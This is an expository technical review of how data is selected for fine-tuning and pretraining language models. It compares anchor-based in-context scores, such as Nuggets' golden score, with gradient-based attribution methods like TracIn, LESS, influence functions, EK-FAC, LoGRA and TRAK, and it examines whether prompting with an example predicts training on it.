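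On a pool of 5.8 million examples that the developers of the Tülu 2 models had gathered, the two anchor sets had similar average scores, 50.9 for the targeted anchors and 50.4 for Arena Hard. Ivison and colleagues took this as a sign that high-quality general anchors transfer to unseen tasks. But the Arena Hard anchors scored 13.8 points higher than the targeted ones on AlpacaEval, which also consists of user requests, and 7.7 points lower on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage.

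On the newer Tülu 3 pool, with Llama 3.1 8B, the trade was much worse:

| Anchors | AlpacaEval | MMLU | TyDiQA | SQuAD | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the seven benchmarks | 80.2 | 62.5 | 72.1 | 90.2 | 76.1 |
| Arena Hard | 84.5 | 57.0 | 49.4 | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| None (balanced random selection) | 72.4 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 87.4 | 74.7 |

Here the general anchors were worse than no anchors, unless the only goal was a chat assistant. They resembled Arena Hard, which is not much like tasks that involve short answers taken from a passage, or questions in Finnish or Swahili.

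Better selection cannot repair this kind of mismatch. Nayak and colleagues prove a bound on the test loss after training on a selected subset *S*, with anchors *Q* and test data *T*:

$$L_T(\theta_S) \le W(S,Q) + W(Q,T) + L_S(\theta_S) + \text{other terms}$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move the examples of one set to turn it into the other. A selection method can shrink the first distance but not the second, which depends only on the anchors and the test data. The proof assumes a convex loss, which language models don't have, so the bound helps identify what can go wrong but doesn't predict how much.

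When a targeted anchor set covers several targets, averaging scores over all of them favours candidates that help a little on each. Ivison and colleagues instead cycle through the tasks, adding the best remaining candidate for each one, and found that averaging the scores across tasks did worse. Nayak and colleagues cycled through individual anchors and found that this usually worked well for small selections. Ranking every candidate by its single best match did consistently worse, perhaps because it filled the selection with matches to a few anchors. Nuggets already computes a gain for every pair of candidate and anchor, so a developer could cycle through its anchors without any extra passes.

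The scoring rule also affects how strongly a targeted anchor set steers the selection. Zhang and colleagues used anchors about sport to score Yahoo Answers questions on many topics. Their method, which puts anchors in the prompt, gave sports questions higher scores than Nuggets-style one-shot scoring did. This fits the suspicion that one-shot scoring largely rewards format, which sports questions share with the others.

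### Anchors from the candidate pool

Drawing anchors from the candidate pool is convenient and guarantees that they resemble the candidates, but the score then measures how much an example helps with data already in the pool. If nine tenths of the pool is trivial questions, about nine tenths of a random anchor set will be too, and the candidates that help with trivial questions will score highest.

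Li and colleagues may have run into this with FLANv2, a collection of conventional language tasks in instruction form. They used K-means to choose 100 anchors from their sample of 50,000 examples, then tested the fine-tuned models on MMLU. Training on the 321 examples with golden scores above 0.9 led to an accuracy of 26.41%, barely better than guessing among four options, while training on 1,361 examples with scores of 0.5 or below led to 34.68%. The larger number of examples could explain the higher accuracy, and Li and colleagues think it does, since MMLU tests a lot of knowledge. They also suggest that a better choice of anchors might help.

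An anchor left in the pool will be scored as a candidate against itself, with its own answer in the prompt. This adds at most 0.001 to its golden score with 1,000 anchors, but up to 0.01 with 100, which can matter near a cut-off. The increase can be larger if the score is the mean gain. The easy solution is to remove the anchors, and any examples that closely resemble them, from the pool before scoring. If the developer also keeps them out of training, the anchor loss remains a fair measure of the result.

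Duplicates among the candidates are harder to handle. KNN-KDE, one method that Nayak and colleagues tested, gives less weight to candidates that resemble many others, so that a hundred variants of one question do not take up a hundred places. On larger selections, combining it with gradient-based scores on Llama 2 7B did better than taking turns, but the advantage was not consistent on another pool of data.

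### Smaller scoring models

The scoring model does not have to be the model that will train on the data. Ni and colleagues scored Alpaca with OPT-125m and OPT-350m, which are about 56 and 20 times smaller than Llama2-7B, and fine-tuned Llama2-7B on the results. With the refined anchors, the top 5% reached these win rates:

| Scoring model | Win rate, top 5% | Overlap with Llama2-7B's top 30% |
|---|---|---|
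| Llama2-7B | 24.47 | 1.00 |
| OPT-350m | 23.98 | 0.70 |
| OPT-125m | 22.11 | 0.65 |

Two unrelated rankings would share 30% of their top 30%, so the agreement between OPT-125m and Llama2-7B is well above chance, but around a third of the examples selected using OPT-125m were not in Llama2-7B's selection. Agreement between the two OPT models was higher, at 0.79.

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences between the three scorers may be noise. The highest win rate in the experiment, 25.47, came from OPT-350m with 1,000 random anchors and the top 30% of the data. The small models also separated good data from bad at least as well as Llama2-7B. With refined anchors, the top half beat the bottom half by 8.3 points when OPT-125m scored the data and by 3.1 when Llama2-7B did.

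The claimed 58-fold saving is hard to reconstruct. Ten times fewer anchors and a model 56 times smaller should reduce the computation by a factor of about 560. The claim may count only the difference in model size, which is close to 58, or it may be a measured reduction in running time, which usually falls by a smaller factor than the number of operations.

Small models differ in how well they work as scorers. Nayak and colleagues tested several with LESS, a method that compares the gradients of candidates and anchors, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the selected examples. Examples selected with SmolLM-135M and SmolLM2-135M matched or beat random selection on all five target tasks, and sometimes beat those selected with Llama 2 7B itself. Pythia-160M, though slightly larger, did no better than random selection on several tasks. The amount of pretraining does not seem to explain which small scorers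 work, since SmolLM2 was pretrained on more than three times as much text as SmolLM and neither was consistently better.

Broader evidence from pretraining suggests that small models respond to data much as large ones do. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Datasets that produced a low loss in a model with 57 million parameters generally did so in one with 760 million parameters, trained with 175 times as much compute. This held even on tests where the small model's answers were no better than guesses. The agreement weakened on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, when the small model used 370 times less compute than the large one.

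Those comparisons are between whole datasets, which are easier to rank than single examples. When Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to choose pretraining data for a large one, every size they tried beat random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model's compute fell to a quarter of the large one's. A small scorer is probably good enough to remove the worst examples but less reliable for ordering the best.

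### Cut-offs and the idea of an absolute score

Even when two models rank candidates similarly, their golden scores can be on very different levels. Li and colleagues scored Alpaca with LLaMA2 and Mistral, both at 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each model on its own selections:

| Golden score | LLaMA2: examples | LLaMA2: win rate | Mistral: examples | Mistral: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
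| Any | 52,002 | 26.47 | 52,002 | 9.85 |
| Above 0.5 | 48,272 | 27.09 | 51,924 | 12.26 |
| Above 0.8 | 10,409 | 33.92 | 36,068 | 11.28 |
| Above 0.85 | 2,411 | 34.98 | 23,147 | 10.60 |
| Above 0.9 | 87 | 27.08 | 9,356 | 13.53 |

A score cut-off of 0.8 keeps 20% of Alpaca for LLaMA2 and 69% for Mistral, perhaps because Mistral is better at using the example in its prompt. The best percentage of the data to keep seems to transfer between models better than the cut-off does. It is about 14% for the original LLaMA, between 5% and 20% for LLaMA2, and 18% for Mistral. This is a good reason to select by percentage, as Ni and colleagues do.

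The Mistral results are weak support for anything more precise. Removing 78 of the 52,002 examples appears to raise Mistral's win rate by 2.4 points, but this is more likely to be noise than a real effect. All its win rates are also strangely low for a model generally stronger than LLaMA, so something may have gone wrong in the fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues nevertheless propose that the golden score "can serve as an absolute metric" of data quality. Their evidence comes from Alpaca-GPT4, which pairs Alpaca's questions with answers from GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one that wrote the original answers. Alpaca-GPT4 has 25,100 examples that scored above 0.8, compared with 5,419 in Alpaca. The new answers are better to train on, since fine-tuning on those that scored above 0.85 gave a win rate of 72.05.

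Li and colleagues scored Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4 each against 100 anchors drawn from that same dataset, so the comparison doesn't show that the score is absolute. GPT-4's answers may have scored higher because they resemble other answers by GPT-4, or because its longer answers are easier to predict from an example in the same style. The Mistral result is more direct evidence against an absolute score, since the quality of Alpaca did not change when a different model scored it.

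A developer comparing two datasets by golden score would have to use the same scoring model and anchor set for both, preferably with anchors taken from neither dataset. Even then, the scores would show only which dataset helps that model more with those anchors, and anchors written by GPT-4 would probably still give higher scores to data that GPT-4 wrote.

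## Influence functions and gradient-based attribution

Placing a candidate in the prompt predicts the effect of training on it indirectly. Taking a training step on the candidate, or estimating the effect from the model's gradients, is more direct. Researchers also evaluate in-context scores by comparing them with gradient-based scores, although most gradient-based scores are estimates too.

### One training step

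The one-step score comes from training a copy of the model on the candidate *z* for a single step and measuring how far the loss on an anchor *a* falls:

$$S(z,a) = \ell(a;\theta) - \ell\big(a;\,\theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\big)$$

This is exact for that one step, but every candidate needs its own step and a fresh evaluation of all the anchors.

A first-order expansion avoids the repetition. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the anchor loss changes by about $\nabla\ell(a;\theta)\cdot\delta$. Here δ is the training step, $-\eta\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$, so

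$$S(z,a) \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell(a;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

This is the gradient dot product, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, derives it the same way. If it is positive, a step on the candidate should lower the anchor loss. Each example now needs only one gradient. A developer who cares about the average anchor loss can average the anchor gradients first and compare every candidate with that single vector. This shortcut doesn't work for the golden score, which needs a separate result for each anchor.

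The expansion leaves out a second-order term, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,\nabla\ell(z)^\top H_a \nabla\ell(z)$, where $H_a$ is the Hessian of the anchor loss. The dot product therefore overstates the benefit of a step where the anchor loss curves upwards. The error grows with the square of the candidate's gradient norm, and candidates with the largest gradients also tend to have the largest scores.

### TracIn and LESS

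One step says little about a whole training run. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, which adds up the change in the anchor loss over every step that used the example. Doing this exactly would take too long, so in practice TracIn uses the gradients at a few saved checkpoints θ₁, θ₂, and so on:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,a) = \sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(a;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

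Using several checkpoints can identify examples that affected the model early in training. Once a model has learned an example well, the example's gradient is close to zero, so a dot product computed at the end of training would be close to zero too.

The sum simplifies training by assuming that each example is used once between checkpoints, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains. The underlying theory also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Using more checkpoints does not always help. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* that conflicting values from different checkpoints can cancel out, and they report that this made TracIn less effective in their experiments.

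Someone choosing data for a future run has no checkpoints yet. *LESS* (2024) gets them from a short warm-up run on a small part of the candidate pool. It also adapts the TracIn formula to the way people fine-tune language models.

Most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to rescale the step. The step therefore doesn't point along the candidate's gradient. LESS replaces that gradient with Γ(*z*), the step Adam would take on the candidate, and leaves the anchor's gradient as it is. It also replaces the dot product with cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores lengths:

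$$\text{LESS}(z,a) = \sum_t \eta_t \cos\big(\nabla\ell(a;\theta_t),\,\Gamma(z;\theta_t)\big)$$

Otherwise candidates with unusually large gradients, often those with short answers, would dominate the ranking.

To save space, LESS computes gradients only for LoRA adapters, which are small matrices that developers add to a model and train in place of its full weights. It then multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter vector. This random projection roughly preserves dot products, so LESS can use the short vectors in place of the original gradients.

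In the original experiments, training on the 5% of the data that LESS selected scored 2 to 5 points higher than training on a random selection, and often beat training on the full dataset. Data selected with one model also worked for training others. However, Ivison and colleagues found in 2025 that selecting data by similarity of internal representations could do better than LESS on larger pools.

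### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics into modern machine learning. Suppose training has found the weights θ\* that minimise the average loss *J* over *N* examples. The influence function estimates how θ\* would change if one example counted slightly more in that loss.

The derivation in *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) starts by adding the example *z* to the training loss with a weight of ε:

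$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the speed at which the minimum moves:

$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$$

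*H* is the Hessian of *J*. Setting ε to 1 adds one copy of the example, and setting it to −1 removes one. Multiplying the movement by the anchor's gradient gives the change in anchor loss. The factor 1/*N* is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking, which leaves

$$I(z,a) = \nabla\ell(a;\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$$

Here a positive score means that the candidate helps. Some papers use the opposite sign, so the convention is worth checking before selecting the top-ranked candidates.

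The influence function differs from the gradient dot product only by including the inverse Hessian. Adding a candidate example can barely move the weights in a direction where the training loss curves steeply, because the loss on the other examples would rise quickly, but it can move them a long way in a flat direction. The inverse Hessian accounts for this by dividing the candidate's gradient by the curvature in each direction.

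An example with only two weights shows how much this can matter. The anchor's gradient is (1, 1), and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5:

| Candidate | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.71 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| Q | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 |

The dot product ranks P first, the influence function ranks Q first, and cosine similarity scores them equally. P has a larger gradient, but on a weight that the rest of the data already constrains quite tightly.

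Both rankings can be right, for different amounts of training. Suppose the model starts at its minimum and then trains on the old data plus the candidate, with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$. If the candidate's and anchor's gradients stay roughly constant, then after *t* steps a weight with curvature *h* has moved in proportion to $(1-(1-\eta h)^t)/h$. After one step, P has lowered the anchor loss by 0.2 and Q by 0.1. After five steps the reductions are almost equal, at 0.46 and 0.45. From the sixth step on, Q's reduction is larger, and with further training the reductions approach the influence-function values of 0.5 for P and 2 for Q. The dot product therefore reflects a candidate's effect at the start of training, while the influence function reflects its effect at the end. Fine-tuning for a few epochs may stop between the two.

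In practice, Hessians have many directions with almost no curvature, and dividing by a number close to zero makes scores very large. Researchers therefore use damping, which adds a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal before inverting it. The choice of λ is important because it can change the ranking. In the example, λ = 3 gives P and Q the same score of 0.29, and a larger λ puts P ahead again. With enough damping, the influence ranking becomes the dot-product ranking.

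### Fitting the calculation into a large model

A model with *n* weights has a Hessian with *n*² entries, or 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries for 7 billion weights. Inverting it takes about *n*³ operations. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that the gradients alone take about 140 terabytes to store for 10,000 examples and a model of this size.

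EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs and leaves out the curvature of the network itself. This matrix has no negative curvature, so with damping it always has an inverse. EK-FAC then drops the interactions between layers, which leaves one smaller matrix per layer.

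The biggest saving comes from treating a layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its outputs. The layer's matrix then becomes a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights, so its full matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two factors have about 10 million in total. The inverse of the product is the Kronecker product of the factors' inverses, so each factor can be inverted separately.

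EK-FAC adds another pass over the data to K-FAC, the basic version. It measures the size of the gradients along each direction K-FAC found and uses these measurements to correct the curvature estimate, but it can't correct the directions. It also covers only linear and convolutional layers, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to use EK-FAC for influence functions and the first to compute them for language models with at least 810 million parameters. EK-FAC needs little storage, but it has to recompute the training gradients whenever someone brings a new set of anchors. A pass over all the training data costs about as much as an epoch of training, which for pretraining often means more than $1 million, according to Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024),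 in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*

Choe and colleagues developed LoGRA so that one pass would be enough. Like LESS, it stores projected gradients, but it never builds the full ones. In a linear layer, the gradient of the weights is a sum of products, one per token:

$$\nabla_W \ell = \sum_t \delta_t\, x_t^\top$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input for token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient at its output. LoGRA shortens both vectors with small projection matrices and multiplies the results. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a projection to about 4,000 numbers, the projection matrices take up about 1 gigabyte, compared with 128 terabytes for a single matrix that projects the full gradient. LoGRA also estimates the curvature in the smaller space. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens, it processed data up to 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC and used as little as a fifth of the GPU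 memory.

With LoGRA, disk space and loading time become the bottleneck. Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Nuggets) found that loading gradients took 96% of the time when they compared 1,000 queries with 233,000 examples. Their method, LoRIF, compresses the stored gradients further. After projection, the gradient for one layer is a small matrix, for instance 32 by 32. LoRIF approximates it as one column times one row, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes as reducing 1,024 numbers to 64.

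Rank-one storage loses detail, but it saves space for a larger projection, which improved accuracy more than storing a small projection precisely. LoRIF also keeps only the leading directions of the curvature matrix. At the same projection size, rank-one storage cut the time for 1,000 queries from 211 seconds to 11, and the simplified curvature matrix cut it further to 7.

### Datamodels and TRAK

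Influence functions predict the result of retraining from a formula. *Datamodels* (2022) takes the opposite approach, which is to retrain many times and fit a predictor to the results. Researchers train many models on random subsets *S* of the data and record each model's loss on an anchor. Linear regression then finds a weight for every training example, so that adding up the weights of the examples in a subset predicts the anchor loss:

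$$L(a; S) \approx \sum_{z \in S} w_{a,z}$$

An example with a negative weight lowers the loss. This predictor assumes that each example has the same effect whatever else is in the subset. That can't be strictly true, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, the predictions almost perfectly matched the outputs of newly trained models when those outputs were averaged over 100 training runs per subset. One reason may be that a fitted weight measures an example's average effect across many subsets, whereas an influence function describes a tiny change to one dataset.

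Datamodels require too many training runs for large language models. *TRAK* (2023) approximates them using gradients from far fewer models. It treats a trained network's output as a linear function of its weights near their final values. This reduces the network to a simple regression problem, where a formula gives the effect of each training example. Random projection keeps the problem small. TRAK's accuracy depends on how good the linear approximation is.

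In *DsDm* (2024), Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry used TRAK-based datamodels to choose pretraining data from about 217 million pieces of web text. They scored the text with models of 125 million parameters and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on the selected text. On a range of benchmarks, these models matched models trained on randomly selected data with twice the compute. Selecting text for its similarity to the target tasks was no better than random selection. The text that DsDm chose for SQuAD included a sofa advertisement and a dictionary entry with repetitive nonsense sentences, both of which a person would probably have removed.

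### Accuracy and cost

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests how well attribution scores predict retraining. Researchers train models on random subsets and predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and results, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Li and colleagues measured it for GPT2-small, with 487 anchors:

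| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for all anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

Accounting for curvature makes LoGRA's LDS about five times that of the dot product with the same projection. But even EK-FAC reaches only 0.39, so these scores leave most of the variation between retrained models unexplained.

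Curvature matters less for predicting the effect of a single training step. On OLMo-3-7B, one extra step on the examples that the dot product ranked highest raised the probability of the target text by 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.55 for LoGRA. The models and data differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the two-weight example, where curvature has little effect after one step. LoRIF, which used a larger projection, raised the probability by 0.99 points.

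With 1,000 anchors, gradient methods need far less computation than Nuggets because they compute one gradient per example instead of running one pass per example-anchor pair. LESS repeats the gradient computation at each checkpoint and adds a warm-up run, but it still needs much less computation than Nuggets.

### Where the assumptions fail

The influence-function derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and that the change to the data is small. Adding up the scores of several examples also assumes that their effects don't interact.

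Language models rarely meet the first two conditions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers seldom train a network to convergence, and that its loss often has flat or downward-curving directions. Damping makes the Hessian invertible but changes what the formula estimates. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work which found that practical influence scores resemble the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly the effect of adjusting an already trained model to fit one example better or worse, with a penalty for changing its weights and its other predictions. The 2023 EK-FAC study checked its estimates against this quantity, not against retraining. That is a drawback for tracing what a model learned in pretraining, but it may matter less for choosing fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning also adjusts an existing model.

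The assumption of small changes fails when developers add or remove whole groups of examples. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) note in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group can move the minimum a long way, so a first-order estimate can be far off. They improved the estimates for linear models by adding second-order terms, which capture interactions between the examples in a group.

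Researchers disagree about whether the inverse Hessian is worth computing when the theory fits poorly. Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network on 200 points, 20 of them mislabelled. The gradient dot product separated the mislabelled points from the correct ones, but influence scores did not. In a logistic regression, where the loss is convex, the two methods agreed almost perfectly. They attribute the failure of the influence scores to inaccurate estimates of the inverse Hessian, and warn that the dot product can also fail if the model has had too little training.

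Hong and colleagues, by contrast, trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and found that more accurate Hessian approximations consistently gave better influence scores. K-FAC's errors in the size of the curvature, which EK-FAC corrects, hurt the scores most. Both findings can hold if a good estimate of the inverse Hessian improves the scores but a bad one makes them worse than using no estimate.

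More recently, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern or fact. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity without curvature was consistently the weakest. The eigenvalue correction that mattered so much for handwritten digits made no clear difference here.

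The methods' success at finding the right sentences varied widely. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, while BM25, the keyword search, reached 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. In the Wikipedia experiment, 66% of K-FAC's top results for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris but not France. Such sentences may still have influenced the answer, since a model can learn from them which names are common. But 22% were fragments like a place and a date, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to the cosine step, which scales all gradients to the same length so that large ones don't dominate. This step can therefore give very short texts too much weight.

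Unrolled differentiation is one way to avoid assuming convergence. It treats the model's final weights as the output of a long calculation, with one stage per training step, and differentiates that calculation with respect to the weight given to an example. The result reflects the learning rate, the order of the data and the point at which training stopped, so in the two-weight example it would give the right ranking after five steps as well as after 500. MAGIC works this way. SOURCE reduces the computation by dividing the run into segments and using an influence-style approximation with EK-FAC in each. Sindlinger and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison because they are hard to scale to many queries. Both also need a training run to differentiate, so a developer choosing data for a future run would first have to do a trial run.

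The other response is to improve the curvature estimate. ASTRA (2025) starts from the EK-FAC estimate and repeatedly corrects it. LoRIF allows larger projections. Both still rely on the assumption that a single snapshot of the model is enough.

This work has so far brought modest benefits for data selection. In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to find the most harmful examples in a set of worked mathematics solutions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 81.1% on GSM8K when fine-tuned without the most harmful 10%. It scored 78.4% when a random 10% was removed, and 80.5% when only examples of middling perplexity were kept. Each result comes from a single training run. When they trained a Qwen model on the same selections, no method consistently beat the others.

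### Dropping back-propagation

Back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients, requires keeping many intermediate results in memory. Several recent methods aim to estimate the effect of training examples without back-propagation, or use it only during setup.

For-Value, which Deng, Zeng and colleagues (2025) developed, uses only the model's output layer. The gradient there has a simple form that a forward pass already provides. For each token, it is the product of the final hidden state *h* and the prediction error *e*, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, minus the predicted probabilities. The dot product between a candidate and an anchor is then a sum over pairs of their tokens:

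$$V(z,a) = \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} (e_k \cdot e'_{k'})\,(h_k \cdot h'_{k'})$$

A pair contributes a lot when the model makes similar errors in similar contexts. Each example needs only one forward pass.

Deng and colleagues tested whether For-Value ranks training examples of the same type as the anchor above the rest. On sentence-transformation tasks with Qwen2.5-1.5B, For-Value reached an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.785 for the gradient dot product and 0.981 for DataInf, which quickly approximates the inverse Hessian. This is an easy test, though, because it only requires recognising the type of task, not predicting the effect of training on it.

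It is also unclear whether attribution should use the output layer's gradients. Ran and colleagues use them too, and found that in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the output layer's squared gradient was up to 27.8 times that of an average layer. Their index was up to 112 times smaller than that of RapidIn, an earlier gradient method. But a large gradient is not necessarily informative, and Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, excluded the output layer from their gradients because they found it noisy.

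*ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full influence formula but replaces every gradient with differences between forward passes. It first shifts the weights in random directions and measures the change in anchor loss, which gives a rough estimate of the anchor gradient. It then uses more forward passes to estimate the product of the inverse Hessian and that gradient. Finally, it moves the weights slightly in the resulting direction and measures how each candidate's loss changes. This last step swaps the roles of anchor and candidate, which is possible because the influence formula is symmetric.

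With Llama-2-7B, the most demanding version of ZOIF needed 13.3 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 34.4 for the same calculation with back-propagation. Running times were similar, at about 44 hours for ZOIF and 43 with back-propagation. Versions with simpler curvature estimates saved less memory, around 2.5 gigabytes.

The selection results are harder to interpret. He et al. selected 10,000 of 200,000 examples for Qwen3-0.6B and averaged the results over three benchmarks. ZOIF's best version scored 51.97, LESS 51.68 and random selection 49.70. The same version of ZOIF's formula scored only 50.17 when it used real gradients instead of estimates. A rough estimate of a gradient shouldn't work better than the gradient itself, so something other than accurate influence estimates probably explains part of ZOIF's result. Nearly all of ZOIF's advantage over random selection came from SQuAD, and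 it did slightly worse than random selection on MMLU.

Influcoder computes gradients only for a sample of the data. Kachler and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity between the LoRA gradients of a few hundred or a few thousand examples. They then train a small text encoder, with as few as 68 million parameters, so that the similarity between two texts' embeddings matches the similarity between their gradients. Scoring a candidate then takes one pass through the encoder. With Qwen3-4B as the target model, scoring was 35 times faster than running LoGRA on that model and 18 times faster than running LoGRA on a 1.7-billion-parameter substitute. With setup time included, Influcoder became faster than LoGRA on the smaller model after 25,000 examples, and faster than LESS after 7,100.

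In a toxicity test, each method had to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give less than 0.01:

| Method | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.659 | 4,801 seconds |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 126 seconds, plus 247 for setup |
| Gradient similarity | 0.631 | 1,373 seconds |
| The same kind of encoder without training on gradients | 0.544 | 126 seconds |
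| DataInf | 0.152 | 5,037 seconds |

The untrained encoder already reaches 0.544, so most of Influcoder's score comes from general text similarity, but training on gradients closes most of the gap to LESS. DataInf did far worse than plain gradient similarity here, although it beat the dot product in the For-Value experiments. A low-compute approximation to the inverse Hessian can evidently help on one task and hurt on another.

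Influcoder copies LoRA cosine similarities and leaves out the inverse Hessian, so it can predict the effects of training only as well as those similarities do. Its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of data it did not see during setup. For an unfamiliar or constantly changing pool, Kachler and colleagues recommend LESS or LoGRA instead.

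## Whether prompting with an example predicts training on it

In-context scores are useful for selecting training data only if a model that has just read a candidate predicts the anchor answers much as it would after training on that candidate. Jiao and colleagues write this assumption as

$$s_1(a \mid z;\theta) \propto s_0(a;\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

The left side is the one-shot score of anchor *a* with candidate *z* in the prompt, and the right side is its zero-shot score after one training step on *z*. If the assumption holds, in-context scores should rank candidates in much the same order as one-step scores and gradient dot products do.

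Selection only requires that the prompt and the training step rank the candidates in the same order, even if the prompt has a far larger effect. The golden score also requires the two effects to have the same sign, because it counts the anchors that improved.

### Attention as a weight update

The theoretical argument for the assumption is based on attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each token use information from earlier ones. The model multiplies each token's vector by two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a key and a value. It compares the current token's query *q* with every key, uses softmax to turn the results into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values.

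Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, removed the softmax and a constant scaling factor, so that the weight on each value is simply the dot product of its key and the query. Let *Z* hold the token vectors of the candidate and *X* those of the test input. Attention over both then splits into two terms:

$$\text{Attn}(q) \approx W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + W_V Z (W_K Z)^\top q = (W_0 + \Delta W)\,q$$

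The first term is what the layer would compute without the candidate, and $W_0$ is short for the matrix in it. The second term adds one product for each token of the candidate:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i (W_V z_i)(W_K z_i)^\top$$

In this simplified layer, putting the candidate in the prompt is therefore equivalent to adding ΔW to the weights. A training step changes a linear layer's weights by a sum of the same form, $-\eta\sum_i \delta_i x_i^\top$, where $x_i$ are the layer's inputs and $\delta_i$ are the gradients at its outputs. Dai and colleagues call the vectors $W_V z_i$ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

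The two updates have the same form, but their terms are computed differently. In training, $\delta_i$ comes from the loss, so it is close to zero when the model already predicts the candidate well. The corresponding term in the prompt, $W_V z_i$, is computed without comparing a prediction with the right answer. A pretrained model might have learned value matrices that produce something like an error signal, but the derivation doesn't show that it has. Training on an example the model has memorized would barely change the model, but the same example could still be a good demonstration in a prompt.

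Restoring the softmax also breaks the neat split. Because the weights must sum to 1, the candidate takes attention away from the test input:

$$\text{Attn}(q) = (1-\lambda)\,\text{Attn}_X(q) + \lambda\,\text{Attn}_Z(q)$$

Here λ is the candidate's share of the attention. If λ is 0.6, the original term shrinks to 40% of its size, whereas in the simplified layer it stays the same. λ also depends on *q*, so no single ΔW works for every token.

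The derivation also leaves out the MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers, hold most of the weights in a typical model, and change during ordinary fine-tuning. It covers only one attention layer, while a real model has dozens, each altering the input to the next. It compares reading a prompt with one round of updates, but fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way.

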